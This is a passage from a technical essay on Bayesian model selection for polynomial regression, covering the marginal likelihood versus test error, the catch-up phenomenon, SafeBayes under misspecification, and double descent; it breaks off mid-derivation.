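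Another argument by Lotfi and colleagues seems weaker. They write the log evidence as the average log likelihood of curves drawn from the posterior, minus a measure of how far the posterior has moved from the prior, and conclude that the evidence is out of line with the averaged predictions people use in practice. The formula is right, but the chain rule also splits the log evidence into a sum in which every term is the score of an averaged prediction. The evidence therefore does score averaged predictions, at every training size rather than only the last.

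They also tested 25 neural networks of varying depth and width on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small labelled photographs. The exact evidence cannot be computed for such models, so they used Laplace's approximation. With a prior precision of 100 on the weights, networks with higher evidence tended to classify new images more accurately. As the precision fell to 0.1 and then 0.001, the correlation between evidence and accuracy became increasingly negative, although the accuracy hardly changed. Tuning a separate precision for each layer made the correlation positive again. These results are a weaker test of the evidence than the Fourier example, because Laplace's approximation is based on one peak of the posterior and heavily penalises the number of weights.

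### The conditional marginal likelihood

The remedy that Lotfi and colleagues propose is to drop the first m − 1 terms of the chain rule:

$$\ln p(t_m,\dots,t_N\mid t_1,\dots,t_{m-1},M)=\sum_{n=m}^{N}\ln p(t_n\mid t_1,\dots,t_{n-1},M)$$

Lotfi and colleagues call this the conditional marginal likelihood. Averaged over orderings, it is the score that Fong and Holmes proposed, and they note that it has the same form as the geometric intrinsic Bayes factor. Lotfi and colleagues, however, use it to get a number that follows test error.

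On the Fourier data, the ranking reversed when Lotfi and colleagues conditioned on most of the 100 points and averaged over 200 orderings. They report 28.9 for order 9 and 11.45 for order 3. The 28.9 is probably a misprint, because it is the same as the order-9 model's full evidence, and because the total score for the 16 points from the 85th onward could not exceed about 22 if the models used the true noise level. Even so, order 9 is well ahead at that stage in the plotted scores for each next point.

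The conditional version also helped in tuning. Lotfi and colleagues drew data from a Gaussian process and varied one setting of its kernel. When they overestimated the noise, the conditional version still followed the test log score as the setting changed, but the full evidence did not. With the correct noise level, both followed it adequately. In regression tasks where a neural network supplies the inputs to a Gaussian process, tuning by the conditional version gave lower test error when data were scarce, but this advantage disappeared as the training set grew.

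The conditional version does not prevent every error. For data from a Gaussian process with a length scale of 4 (the distance over which its curves typically vary), maximising the full evidence gave length scales that were too long on average, especially with fewer than 20 points, so the fitted curves were too smooth. Lotfi and colleagues attribute this to choosing a single length scale and ignoring the uncertainty about it, and they say the conditional version has the same fault. Tuning many settings to maximise the conditional version can also overfit the held-back points. Lotfi and colleagues raise the same objection to MacKay's advice to keep looking for models with higher evidence, because a long enough search will find a prior concentrated on the noise in one data set.

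### A correction and a reply

Andreas Kirsch examined the paper in *On Bayesian Model Selection*, a blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR. He found that the first version's code for the neural-network comparison computed the ordinary validation loss of a network trained on 80% of the data instead of the conditional marginal likelihood. Lotfi and colleagues corrected this in the second version. In a reply that Kirsch printed in full, they wrote that the error affected one panel of one figure, that the corrected result was qualitatively the same, and that almost all their other experiments used exact calculations. The Fourier example used exact calculations.

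Kirsch also compared the two versions of the panel. The first version mistakenly showed the validation loss of predictions averaged over the posterior, and this loss followed test accuracy more closely than the conditional marginal likelihood in the corrected version. Lotfi and colleagues had reported the opposite, but they had compared against the validation loss of a single fit. They replied that they had meant only to show how a small change to the evidence brings it closer to test error, not to replace cross-validation.

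To show that no criterion is always reliable, Kirsch compared three Bayesian linear regression models with 64 inputs and up to 500 training points. The models had different prior widths and noise levels, and all were wrong to some degree. The full evidence did not identify the model that predicted best. The conditional evidence, which used half the data for learning and half for scoring, identified it only after about four-fifths of the data had been added. Kirsch concludes that cross-validation is often more reliable for prediction after training, and that evidence-like scores suit models that keep learning from each new observation.

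### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent results come from neural networks and are mixed. *Position* (2025) argues that many measures meant to predict how well a network generalises are fragile, but makes an exception for a PAC-Bayes bound built on the marginal likelihood. Citing earlier experiments by Valle-Pérez and Louis, it reports that this bound tracks how fast test error falls as the training set grows. Predicting that rate is a different task from picking the best of several models for a fixed training set size.

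*Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (2026) is less favourable to marginal likelihood. LoRA adapts a large pretrained network by training a few added weights, and the paper compares ways of setting the prior on those weights. In four settings, choosing the prior by marginal likelihood gave a test accuracy between 0.923 and 0.940, within 0.002 of the paper's own method. But its predicted probabilities were worse, with an average log loss on test data (lower is better) between 0.32 and 0.63, against 0.17 to 0.33 for the paper's method.

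The choice of test error measure therefore matters as well. The log evidence is a sum of log scores, which depend on the stated uncertainty as well as the predicted value. Two models that predict the same curve with different error bars have the same squared error but different log scores. *Are You Using Test Log-Likelihood Correctly?* (Deshpande et al.) gives simple examples in which ranking models by log score on test data contradicts ranking them by RMS error. So even if the evidence ranked the degrees exactly as the test log score does, the degree it chose might not have the lowest squared error.

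### An experiment that would settle it

For polynomials with Gaussian noise, the evidence, conditional evidence and leave-one-out score can all be computed exactly, and so can the true test risk if the experimenter chooses the curve. The experimenter would choose a set of curves, some of them polynomials and some not, and draw many noisy samples from each at several sizes, from perhaps ten points to a thousand. They would fit each degree once to every sample, with one prior per degree, and rank the fits by evidence, conditional evidence, leave-one-out score and true risk. The useful result would be how much higher the risk of each criterion's choice is than the lowest risk among the fits, at each sample size.

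Comparisons have to cover several sample sizes because rankings can change with sample size. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026) compares two ways of getting error bars from neural networks: training several networks (an ensemble) and randomly switching off units (dropout). On artificial data, the ensemble was almost certainly better with 30 training points and dropout with 50 or more. On a data set about energy, dropout was better with 50 points and the ensemble with 200.

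Wallace's simulations come closest among the polynomial studies to testing whether the model with the highest evidence predicts best, but Wallace did not compute the evidence and used a single prior scale for each data set.

The prior would have to vary too, because that is where the two sides differ. MacKay's position implies that the extra risk from choosing by evidence should be small whenever the prior describes the curves reasonably well, and should shrink as the analyst improves the prior. Lotfi and colleagues' position implies that at intermediate sample sizes the evidence will keep favouring the simpler model after the more flexible one starts to predict better, even with priors a careful analyst would accept. Their Fourier example does not settle which position is right, because its prior was badly wrong at high frequencies and correcting it removed the problem.

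## What happens when the true curve is not a polynomial

MacKay's proof that the true model has the highest evidence on average assumes that the true model is one of the candidates. Bishop's data come from a sine wave, which is not a polynomial of any degree, so none of the candidates is the true model. Statisticians call such a set of models misspecified. The degree that predicts best then depends on the number of data points.

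### The best degree grows with the data

Suppose the analyst measures the same sine curve at more evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, with the same noise variance of 0.09. The number of points should not affect the analyst's prior belief about the curve, so each shape's typical contribution to the height stays the same. For shapes of unit length, this requires a prior variance of s² = N/10, which is 1 at ten points and grows with N.

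Going from degree 3 to degree 5 adds two shapes, and the sine contains nothing of the fourth-degree one. Averaged over the noise, the log evidence changes by

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}\left(\frac{\theta_5^2}{2\sigma^2}+1\right)-\ln\left(1+\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where θ₅² is the squared projection of the sine on the fifth-degree shape. At ten points θ₅² is 0.0651 and the change is −1.2. If θ₅² grew exactly in proportion to N, the change would turn positive at about 105 points. The growth is a little slower than that, because the cubic misses the sine most at the two ends of the interval, and the end points make up a smaller share of a larger sample. Allowing for this moves the crossing to about 167 points. (The fifth-degree shape covers its own penalty from about 60 points, the "several dozen" of the earlier estimate, but a degree-5 polynomial also has to carry the useless fourth-degree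 shape.)

Degree 5 starts to predict better than degree 3 much sooner. At the measured inputs, its two extra coefficients add 2σ² = 0.18 to the total variance and remove a squared bias of θ₅². Its risk is therefore lower once θ₅² exceeds 0.18, which happens at about 33 data points. The same calculation applies to the step from degree 5 to degree 7.

| step | higher degree predicts better from | higher degree has more evidence from | excess risk of the lower degree at the second crossing, relative to the higher |
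|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 | 33 points | 167 points | 2.1 times |
| 5 to 7 | 9,700 points | 104,000 points | 3.4 times |

Between the two crossings, choosing by evidence gives a simpler polynomial than the one that predicts best. The increase in error is small in absolute terms because noise makes up nearly all of the error for both polynomials. With 100 points, the expected RMS error on a new measurement is 0.314 for the cubic and 0.309 for degree 5.

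The sine is smooth, so its projections onto higher-degree polynomials shrink very fast and the best degree rises slowly. A curve with a corner needs many more terms, as MacKay found when the evidence on his data set X peaked at 38 coefficients.

Rich and Durán-Martín, in *Bayesian model selection demo for polynomial regression*, adapt a demonstration by Ghahramani to show that the evidence favors a more complex polynomial as data arrive. Their true curve is the parabola (x − 4)², with noise of standard deviation 5, and they compare degrees 1, 2 and 3 on 5 points and then on 30. With 5 points, the evidence for the straight line is about 31 times that for the parabola. With 30, the log evidence for the parabola is higher than that for the line by about 80. Their code subtracts ½ ln 2π for each coefficient instead of each data point, which raises the five-point ratio from 31 to 78 but does not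 change the winner. Because the true curve is one of the candidates, more data would not push the choice far beyond degree 2, whereas with the sine the chosen degree keeps rising.

### Finding the true degree or predicting well

A selection method is consistent if, when the true model is on the list, the probability of choosing it approaches 1 as data accumulate. BIC and Bayes factors are usually consistent, but AIC and leave-one-out cross-validation are not, because they keep including unnecessary terms at a constant rate. However, when no model on the list is true but higher degrees approximate the true curve ever more closely, predictions from AIC and leave-one-out cross-validation improve at the fastest possible rate, while predictions from BIC and Bayes factors can be worse by a factor that grows with ln N. For the sine curve, AIC switches from degree 3 to degree 5 at about 33 points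 on average, which is where degree 5 begins to predict better.

Yang (2005) proved in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?* that no method can be both consistent and minimax-rate optimal. Minimax-rate optimality means that a method's risk on the worst-case curve shrinks at the fastest rate any method can achieve.

A single doubtful coefficient shows why. Leaving it out adds θ² to the risk, and keeping it adds σ². To exclude useless terms almost surely in large samples, a consistent method must require an ever larger projection before it accepts a term. BIC keeps a term only if c² exceeds σ² ln N, which is 13.8σ² for a million points. If the true θ² is half of that, 6.9σ², BIC leaves the term out about 86% of the time, and its average risk is about six times that of always keeping the term. If θ² is half the threshold at every N, this ratio grows without limit. AIC requires only that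 c² exceed 2σ², so its risk is never more than about 1.7 times that of always keeping the term. Yang's theorem extends the conflict to every method of selecting models and to methods that average them.

*Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC* shows another kind of conflict by constructing pairs of regression models in which BIC almost surely ends up choosing the smaller model, even though the larger one predicts a fresh copy of the data better.

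*Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) proposes an index, computed from the data, for deciding whether a model on the list is effectively true. The analyst then uses BIC if one is and AIC if none is. If the index can tell the two cases apart, the combined method predicts efficiently in both. This does not contradict Yang, because efficiency on each fixed curve as N grows is a weaker property than a guarantee about the worst curve at every N. In *Prediction/Estimation with Simple Linear Models*, Yang (2006) questions the common advice to use BIC when the truth is finite-dimensional, even for a straight line whose slope may be zero. A true model that includes a very weak coefficient can predict worse than a false model that omits it.

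### The catch-up phenomenon

The gap between 33 and 167 points in the sine example is an instance of what *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2011) calls the catch-up phenomenon. A complex model scores poorly at first, and its later, better predictions take time to make up the deficit. The same effect kept the evidence in favor of Lotfi and colleagues' order-3 Fourier model.

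Their main illustration uses text. One model predicts each character of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from the character before it, and the other from the two characters before it. The book uses 84 different symbols, so the first model has about 7,000 parameters and the second about 586,000. After 26,000 characters, the simple model's total log loss is 7,200 bits lower. The complex model predicts better from there on, but its total loss does not fall below the simple model's until about character 58,000. For the 32,000 characters in between, Bayesian model averaging follows the worse predictor.

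The deficit is that large because the models differ by more than half a million parameters. Van Erven and colleagues also work out a case with one extra parameter, the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1. If the true mean is 1/√n₀, it is better to assume a mean of zero up to n₀ observations and to estimate the mean after that. The evidence favors estimating the mean only when (ln n)/n falls below 1/n₀, which for n₀ = 100 happens at about 650 observations.

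Their remedy is to put the prior on schedules instead of on models. A schedule might be "predict with degree 3 for the first 40 points, then with degree 5". Writing k_s(n) for the model that schedule s uses at point n, the switch distribution gives the data the probability

$$p_{\text{sw}}(\mathbf{t})=\sum_{s}\pi(s)\prod_{n=1}^{N}p_{k_s(n)}(t_n\mid t_1,\dots,t_{n-1})$$

Ordinary model averaging is the special case in which no schedule switches models. A recursive algorithm sums over the enormous number of schedules in time proportional to the number of points times the number of models. On *Alice*, the switch distribution moves to the complex model almost as soon as that model starts to predict better.

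The method is consistent under conditions slightly stronger than those for Bayes factors. Van Erven and colleagues also prove that its cumulative risk, the sum of the risks at every sample size from 1 to N, is in the long run as low as that of any selection criterion, provided the true curve is hard enough to learn. In an earlier version of the paper, van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008) study how to choose the number of bars in a histogram. The worst-case cumulative risk in that problem grows as N^(1/3) with switching. It appears to grow faster by a factor of (ln N)^(2/3) with ordinary averaging, though they had simulations and no formal proof for the averaging result.

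The method appears to escape Yang's theorem because it is judged by cumulative risk. Yang's worst curve can change with N, whereas a sum over sample sizes keeps the curve fixed. For risk at a single sample size the conflict remains, but it can be made very mild. Van der Pas and Grünwald's *Almost the Best of Three Worlds* shows that, for two nested models, a switching criterion is consistent and comes within a factor of ln ln N of the best worst-case rate. For a million points, ln ln N is 2.6, while ln N is 13.8.

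Switching would do little for the sine at these sample sizes. On average, the degree-5 polynomial is never more than 1.7 units of log evidence behind the cubic. One of the priors that van Erven and colleagues suggest assigns probability 1/(t(t+1)) to a switch after point t. Under this prior, a first switch between the 30th and the 45th point has a probability of about 0.012, which is a penalty of more than 4 units. The method is useful when the models differ by many parameters or the list of models is long, but it gains little when polynomial degrees rise one at a time.

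### The Bayesian reply

Some Bayesians told van Erven and colleagues that the catch-up phenomenon is "garbage in, garbage out". There is a good argument for this. In the 2008 paper's example, the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, switching beat model averaging by about 40,000 bits. By the same 1/K bound that limited Belot's example, anyone who believed the models and priors should have given a gain that large a probability of at most 2⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰. The models or the priors were therefore wrong, and the Bayesian advice is to find better ones. Van Erven and colleagues answer that correct priors may be impossible to obtain, and that a practitioner in a hurry has to make the best of imperfect models.

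For polynomials, the Bayesian advice is at least partly easy to follow. With a prior that halves the variance with each degree, the crossing from degree 3 to degree 5 comes at about 112 points instead of 167, and a smooth prior over curves of unlimited degree removes the need to choose a degree. Van Erven and colleagues accept this in principle but are unsure which such prior to use, since some give the best possible rate and others can make Bayesian inference inconsistent.

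### When the noise model is wrong too

In the sine example, the true curve was missing from the list, but the noise was Gaussian with the same variance everywhere, as assumed. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, put the true curve on the list but made the noise assumption false, and the results were much worse.

The long first version of the paper, by Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), gives an example in which the true curve is the flat line y = 0 and the candidates are polynomials of degree 0 to 50. Each data point depends on a fair coin toss. On heads, x is uniform between −1 and 1 and y is Gaussian noise around zero. On tails, the point is exactly (0, 0). About half the points therefore lie exactly on the true line, and there are no outliers. The models assume a single noise variance, which is estimated from the data.

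With 100 such points, the average curve under the Bayesian posterior oscillates visibly, though less than the least-squares curve. The main experiments replace the powers of x with up to 50 or 100 independent Gaussian inputs, four of which affect y. The squared error of standard Bayesian averaging is about three times the best achievable until about 100 points, then falls slowly, taking longer to recover with 100 candidate inputs than with 50. When the noise variance really is constant, standard Bayes does very well, and the extra candidates do no harm.

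Points lying exactly on the true line can make a wiggly polynomial more probable because the flat-line model has one noise variance, so it has to predict the same spread at x = 0, where there is none, as everywhere else. Averaging over wiggly polynomials that all pass close to zero at x = 0 gives narrower predictions there than elsewhere. This imitates a noise level that changes with x and matches the data better. The averaged prediction has a better log score than the best single model on the list. After about 90 data points, its lead was so large that it would have a probability below e⁻³⁰ if the model and prior were right. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. The evidence correctly measured which models gave the data high probability, but the resulting curve was a poor estimate of the true one.

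In *Bayesian Inconsistency Under Model Misspecification*, De Heide, Grünwald and van Ommen show the same overfitting with a Fourier basis, so it is not specific to powers of x. Using a single high-degree model with a prior on its coefficients does not prevent it either. Grünwald and van Ommen found the same problem in Bayesian ridge regression with the number of inputs fixed at 50, even when they set the strength of the prior by maximising the evidence.

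### A power on the likelihood

Their repair raises the likelihood to a power η before applying Bayes' theorem:

$$p_\eta(\mathbf{w}\mid\mathbf{t})\;\propto\;p(\mathbf{t}\mid\mathbf{w})^{\eta}\;p(\mathbf{w})$$

Raising the likelihood to a power η gives the ordinary posterior when η = 1 and removes the influence of the data when η = 0. For a fixed degree, this changes the fitted curve exactly as multiplying the ridge penalty by 1/η would. With η = 0.4, 100 points count roughly as 40.

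SafeBayes, Grünwald and van Ommen's method for choosing η, goes through the data in order. For each candidate η, it computes the loss on the next point for single curves drawn from the posterior, averages those losses, and adds up the averages over the sample. It then picks the η with the lowest total loss. It scores the curves one at a time because only a mixture of them can imitate the changing noise level. In the polynomial example, SafeBayes picked η ≈ 0.4 and gave a curve close to the flat line. In the main experiments, it was far better than standard Bayes when the noise assumption was false, and only slightly worse when it was true.

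This does not clearly show that error on new data is a better criterion than the evidence. AIC, BIC and several forms of cross-validation all had severe problems when Grünwald and van Ommen used them to select the number of inputs on the same data. Leave-one-out cross-validation worked when they used it to set η by squared error, but failed badly when they used log score instead.

The result has other limits, most of which Grünwald and van Ommen state themselves:

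- The example is extreme, and anyone who plotted the data would notice the pile of points at the origin. When the easy points are merely close to (0, 0), the effect persists but is smaller.
- With a finite list of models, standard Bayes recovers in the end. That it would never recover with an unlimited list is an extrapolation from the experiments.
- Fixing the noise variance well above its average value prevents the failure. One of the alternative priors they tried also worked, until they increased the share of easy points.
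- SafeBayes can choose a different η if the same data arrive in a different order. In their supplement, Grünwald and van Ommen add that some misspecified problems defeat it altogether.

Later work treats the power on the likelihood as a general tool, with no agreed way to set it. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, lists SafeBayes alongside methods that choose the power so that the posterior's error bars have the right coverage or match a bootstrap (a way of estimating uncertainty by reweighting the data). These other methods aim more for reliable error bars than for a better curve. Jewson also notes that the effect of a wrong model, unlike that of a poor prior, generally does not fade as data accumulate, and that a better model would remove many of the problems. For the pile of points at the origin, the better model lets the noise variance change with x.

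### Evidence that would settle the matter

Nobody seems to know how often real data produce the bad kind of misspecification. Grünwald and van Ommen cite one test on real data, a 2013 thesis by Jansen, in which ordinary Bayesian regression did somewhat better than a method with a tuned power on most of the data sets. They point out that the method was a hybrid which also failed on their artificial data, so the thesis did not really test SafeBayes.

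A more direct test would be to draw small samples of various sizes from many large regression data sets and measure the test error on the remaining points. Each sample would get four fits: the degree with the highest evidence, the degree chosen by leave-one-out, a high degree with a smooth prior, and the same high degree with the likelihood raised to a power. Repeating the fits with a noise variance that can depend on x would show whether modelling the noise makes the power unnecessary. If it usually does, the Bayesian advice to improve the model is enough. If the power still lowers the error on data whose faults are hard to see in a plot, the case for departing from Bayes' theorem is much stronger.

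The same samples would show how much the catch-up phenomenon matters if we recorded the sample size at which a higher degree starts to predict better than a lower one and the size at which its evidence becomes higher. For the sine, the second size is five times the first, and choosing the degree by evidence adds about 0.005 to the RMS error with 100 points. The increase could be larger for real curves with corners or jumps, for which the useful degree rises quickly.

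## Test error when there are more coefficients than data points

Bishop's plot of the test error stops at degree 9, where the polynomial has ten coefficients for ten data points and the fitted curve swings wildly. If an analyst raises the degree further, to 20 or 200, the test error often falls again. Polson and Sokolov (2025), in *Bayesian Double Descent*, conclude from a polynomial example that there is no need to search for the best degree, because "we just over-parametrise and get a good model for free!" If they are right, much of the dispute over how to choose a degree is pointless.

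### Which curve least squares picks

The interpolation threshold is the degree at which a polynomial first has as many coefficients as there are data points, which is N − 1. Above it, infinitely many polynomials pass through every point and all have zero training error, so least squares needs an extra rule to select one. The usual rule takes the coefficients with the smallest sum of squares, which gives the minimum-norm fit:

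$$\mathbf{w}=\Phi^{\mathsf T}(\Phi\Phi^{\mathsf T})^{-1}\,\mathbf{t}$$

The height of this curve at a new x equals the Gaussian-process prediction given earlier if the noise variance is set to zero. The minimum-norm fit is therefore the posterior mean when every coefficient has the same prior variance and the measurements are assumed to contain no error.

Suppose the true curve has height 1 everywhere, and we measure it at two points, x = 0.8 and x = 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.3. We want to predict the height at x = 0, where every term of the polynomial except the constant is zero. The degree-0 fit predicts the average of the two targets, t₁ and t₂. At degree 1, the threshold, the line through both points predicts 5t₁ − 4t₂. At higher degrees, the formula above gives the weights on the two targets.

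| degree | smallest singular value | weights on the targets | average prediction | expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.045 |
| 1 | 0.105 | 5.00, −4.00 | 1.00 | 3.69 |
| 2 | 0.197 | 2.87, −2.00 | 0.87 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 0.292 | 1.97, −1.20 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 0.565 | 1.02, −0.44 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.851 | 0.68, −0.19 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| no limit | 1.67 | 0.36, 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

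The error jumps at degree 1 because the large weights of opposite sign amplify the noise. It then falls as the weights shrink. But the average prediction also shrinks towards zero, which adds a new source of bias, and after degree 6 this bias grows faster than the variance falls. The lowest error past the threshold is six times that of the flat line.

### Why the variance peaks at the threshold

A singular value of Φ measures how far the heights at the inputs move when the coefficients change by one unit in a given direction. If a singular value is tiny, the data hardly constrain the coefficients in that direction, and a small error in the targets causes a large change in them. At degree 1 in the example, the smallest singular value is 0.105, so a target error in the corresponding direction is multiplied by about 9.5 in the coefficients.

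The smallest singular value must reach its minimum at the threshold, where the number of coefficients equals the number of data points. Below the threshold, each added power of x allows new combinations of coefficients, and one of them may change the polynomial's values at the inputs even less than the earlier combinations did. Above it, the smallest singular value corresponds to the pattern of values at the inputs that is hardest to produce, and each added power can only make that pattern easier to produce.

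Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Double Descent Demystified*, break the error from this source into a sum over the singular directions. Each term is a product of three factors:

- one over the singular value
- how far the new input extends in that direction
- how much of the error that even the best model would make on the training targets lies in that direction

The test error rises sharply only when all three factors are large. Schaeffer and colleagues removed each factor in turn, on artificial data and on three real data sets, and the peak disappeared every time. In their polynomial example, they fit 2x + cos(25x) with between 1 and 200 Legendre polynomials.

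For features drawn at random, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the variance below the threshold as σ²γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the number of coefficients divided by the number of data points. The variance is σ² at γ = 0.5 and 19σ² at γ = 0.95.

*Double Descent Demystified* points out that test error can peak even when the data have no random noise, because the part of the true curve that the model cannot represent also acts as an error. In *Double Descent*, Trefethen (2026) fits polynomials to 51 evenly spaced, noise-free values of tanh(10x). The maximum error exceeds ten million at degree 50, then falls until about degree 58.

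### Where the name comes from

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, named this pattern "double descent". They wanted to explain why large neural networks that fit their training data perfectly still predict well. They fitted linear models with increasing numbers of random wave-shaped features to 10,000 images of handwritten digits. At 10,000 features, the model was useless for classifying new digits. With more features, its accuracy improved and exceeded the best accuracy reached with fewer than 10,000.

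Belkin and colleagues argue that a larger class of curves contains more curves that fit the data, so the one with the smallest norm can be smoother. When they fitted ten points with random hinge-shaped functions, the coefficient norm was about 695 with 40 functions and 159 with 4,000. They call choosing the smoothest perfect fit a form of Occam's razor. They also report that test error typically falls below its first minimum during the second descent.

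The pattern was known before it had this name. Wilson traces it at least to Opper, about three decades earlier. Trefethen notes that the rise in test error goes back to 1901, when the mathematician Runge described the oscillations of high-degree interpolation, and that the methods behind the fall date from the 1970s.

### Polson and Sokolov's sine curve

Polson and Sokolov fit Legendre polynomials of degree 1 to 50 to 20 observations of sin(5x) between −1 and 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.3. When there are more coefficients than observations, they use the minimum-norm solution. The best fit is at degree 5. The test error peaks around degree 20, close to degree 19, where the number of coefficients equals the number of observations. It falls again beyond about degree 30.

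Their text compares degree 50 with the peak, where the error is much higher, but someone choosing a model needs the comparison with degree 5. We can calculate this at the 20 inputs without simulation. Any fit above the threshold passes through every data point, as Bishop's degree-9 curve does, so its expected squared error from the sine there is the noise variance, 0.09. Least squares at degree 5 has a variance of 6 × 0.09/20 = 0.027, and the part of the sine above degree 5 adds about 0.005. The total is about 0.032, roughly a third of the error at degree 50.

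Predictions between the inputs could in principle reverse this, and they depend on the basis. The calculation is exact if we move the 20 inputs to the Chebyshev points, which are the cosines of evenly spaced angles, and replace the Legendre polynomials with the Chebyshev polynomials T_k, defined by T_k(cos θ) = cos kθ. At these inputs, T₃₅ and T₄₅ both equal −T₅, so the three cannot be distinguished from the data. The minimum-norm fit splits the measured fifth-degree component among them.

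The table gives the expected squared distance from the sine, averaged over the angle θ.

| basis | degree 5 | degree 19 | degree 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T_k | 0.033 | 0.090 | 0.452 |
| T_k/√k | 0.033 | 0.090 | 0.073 |
| T_k/k | 0.033 | 0.090 | 0.071 |

With the plain basis, the fit splits the fifth-degree component equally among the three look-alike terms, so the fit at degree 50 is terrible. Dividing T_k by k means that high-degree terms need larger coefficients to reach the same height, so the fit uses them less and 97% of the fifth-degree component stays in the degree-5 term. The error then shows a second descent, from 0.090 to 0.071, but it ends at more than twice the error of degree 5. For new measurements, including noise, the RMS error is 0.35 at degree 5 and 0.40 at degree 50.

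So the model has a drawback, but it is a reasonable fallback for someone who cannot search over degrees, provided the basis is good. Test error in the table does not spike at degree 19 because the polynomials up to that degree are orthogonal at Chebyshev points, so no singular value is tiny. With evenly spaced or random inputs, a spike at this threshold is a much greater risk.

### The basis decides whether the second descent helps

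Wein and Wojtowytsch (2026), in *The Double Descent and Runge Phenomena in Overparametrized Polynomial Interpolation*, prove that for the plain Chebyshev basis and any fixed, noise-free data, the mean squared size of the minimum-norm polynomial shrinks to zero as the degree goes to infinity. A polynomial of very high degree with small coefficients can have a narrow spike at each data point and be almost zero elsewhere. The second descent then leads to a curve that predicts about as well as the zero function. A constant usually does better if the true curve's average is not zero.

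They conjecture that fits with Legendre polynomials approach the same limit, but much more slowly, because these polynomials shrink roughly as 1/√k. In their plots with 15 points and degree 1,000, the Legendre fits still roughly follow the target. If the conjecture is right, Polson and Sokolov's curve looks good at degree 50 because the fit has barely begun to decay toward zero. The error would eventually climb to that of the zero function, which is 0.53 for sin(5x).

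Fits that use plain powers of x behave differently again. Wein and Wojtowytsch get excellent fits to exp(3x − 3) with 15 points and degree 1,000. For |x| and Runge's example, 1/(1 + 25x²), the fits oscillate badly near the ends, even at Chebyshev points, where the degree-14 polynomial avoids this problem. Wein and Wojtowytsch can prove good behaviour only for functions whose power series has no negative coefficients, which excludes the sine, and only when the fit minimises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values instead of the sum of their squares.

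Trefethen's tanh fit also stays poor after the second descent in test error, but penalizing higher degrees improves it. He writes that, for a one-dimensional problem like this, underdetermined least squares "cannot compete with more targeted methods".

Test error in the second descent can fall below its first minimum when the models below the threshold all predict poorly. *Double Descent* (2024), a paper on linear models, argues that the phenomenon is due to underfitting, since the improvement comes from larger models that can finally approximate the true curve. Its simulation uses a fourth-degree polynomial in several variables, with just enough data for the cubic to reach the threshold, so the first model that can represent the true function is past the threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues' cos(25x) is similar, because no low-degree polynomial can follow such a fast wave. Extra terms help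 little with a single slow sine wave, which a low-degree polynomial can already fit well.

### Two kinds of complexity on one axis

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that double descent does not contradict the classical U-shaped curve. They prove that the minimum-norm fit is the same as ordinary least squares on N basis functions built beforehand from the inputs alone. In the two-point example at degree 6, the fitted curve is always a weighted sum of two fixed curves, 1 + 0.8x + … + 0.8⁶x⁶ and 1 + x + … + x⁶. The targets determine only the two weights, although the polynomial has seven coefficients.

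On this account, adding coefficients below the threshold means fitting more numbers, while adding them above it means fitting the same number on a richer basis. Either change alone produces an error curve that has one minimum or only falls. Double descent appears when a plot shows one curve followed by the other. Curth and colleagues supported this with experiments on the same digit images. Switching from one kind of growth to the other at different points moved the peak away from the threshold, and switching several times produced several peaks. When they plotted the error against an effective number of parameters computed for unseen inputs, the double descent curve became U-shaped.

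This settles how to describe the plot, but an analyst can't use it to predict whether the richer basis will be a good one, which decided the outcome for the sine.

### A penalty removes the peak

The minimum-norm fit matches noisy targets exactly, but ridge regression does not. In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) ask whether a well-chosen ridge penalty prevents the peak in test error. Their main example has 500 coefficients, independent random inputs of equal variance, and noise with standard deviation 0.5. The test error spikes when the number of samples nears 500 if there is no penalty, but falls steadily as samples are added if the best penalty is used.

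They prove that this holds for any true coefficients in such a setting. The best λ is dσ²/‖β‖², where d is the number of coefficients, σ² is the noise variance and ‖β‖² is the sum of the squared true coefficients. In the example, it is 125. This λ is the noise variance divided by the average squared coefficient, which is the penalty a Bayesian would use after setting the prior variance correctly. They also prove that larger models never do worse with the best penalty, but in that result each model is fitted to a random projection of the inputs.

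Polynomials do not meet these conditions, since the powers of x are strongly correlated and come in a fixed order. The two-point example shows how much still holds for polynomials. The third column of the table below uses λ = 0.09, which corresponds to a prior standard deviation of 1 on each coefficient. The last two columns give the log evidence, averaged over the noise.

| degree | squared error, minimum norm | squared error, λ = 0.09 | log evidence, noise 0.3 | log evidence, noise assumed zero |
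|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.045 | 0.043 | −2.00 | none |
| 1 | 3.69 | 0.23 | −2.10 | −4.82 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 0.33 | −2.25 | −2.62 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.34 | −2.42 | −2.44 |
| 6 | 0.28 | 0.32 | −2.88 | −2.82 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.34 | −3.31 | −3.27 |

The penalty cuts the error at the threshold by a factor of 16. Tuning λ for the straight line lowers its error only a little more, to 0.22, which is still five times that of the flat line. A penalty prevents the very large errors that too high a degree can cause, but a larger polynomial can still have a higher test error than a smaller one.

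### What the evidence does past the threshold

With the right noise level, the log evidence in the table declines smoothly through degree 1, where the minimum-norm error is 80 times higher than at degree 0. The general formula explains why. Let C be the covariance that the current model gives to the targets, and let **φ** list the heights of a new basis function at the inputs, with prior variance s² on its coefficient. Adding it changes the log evidence by

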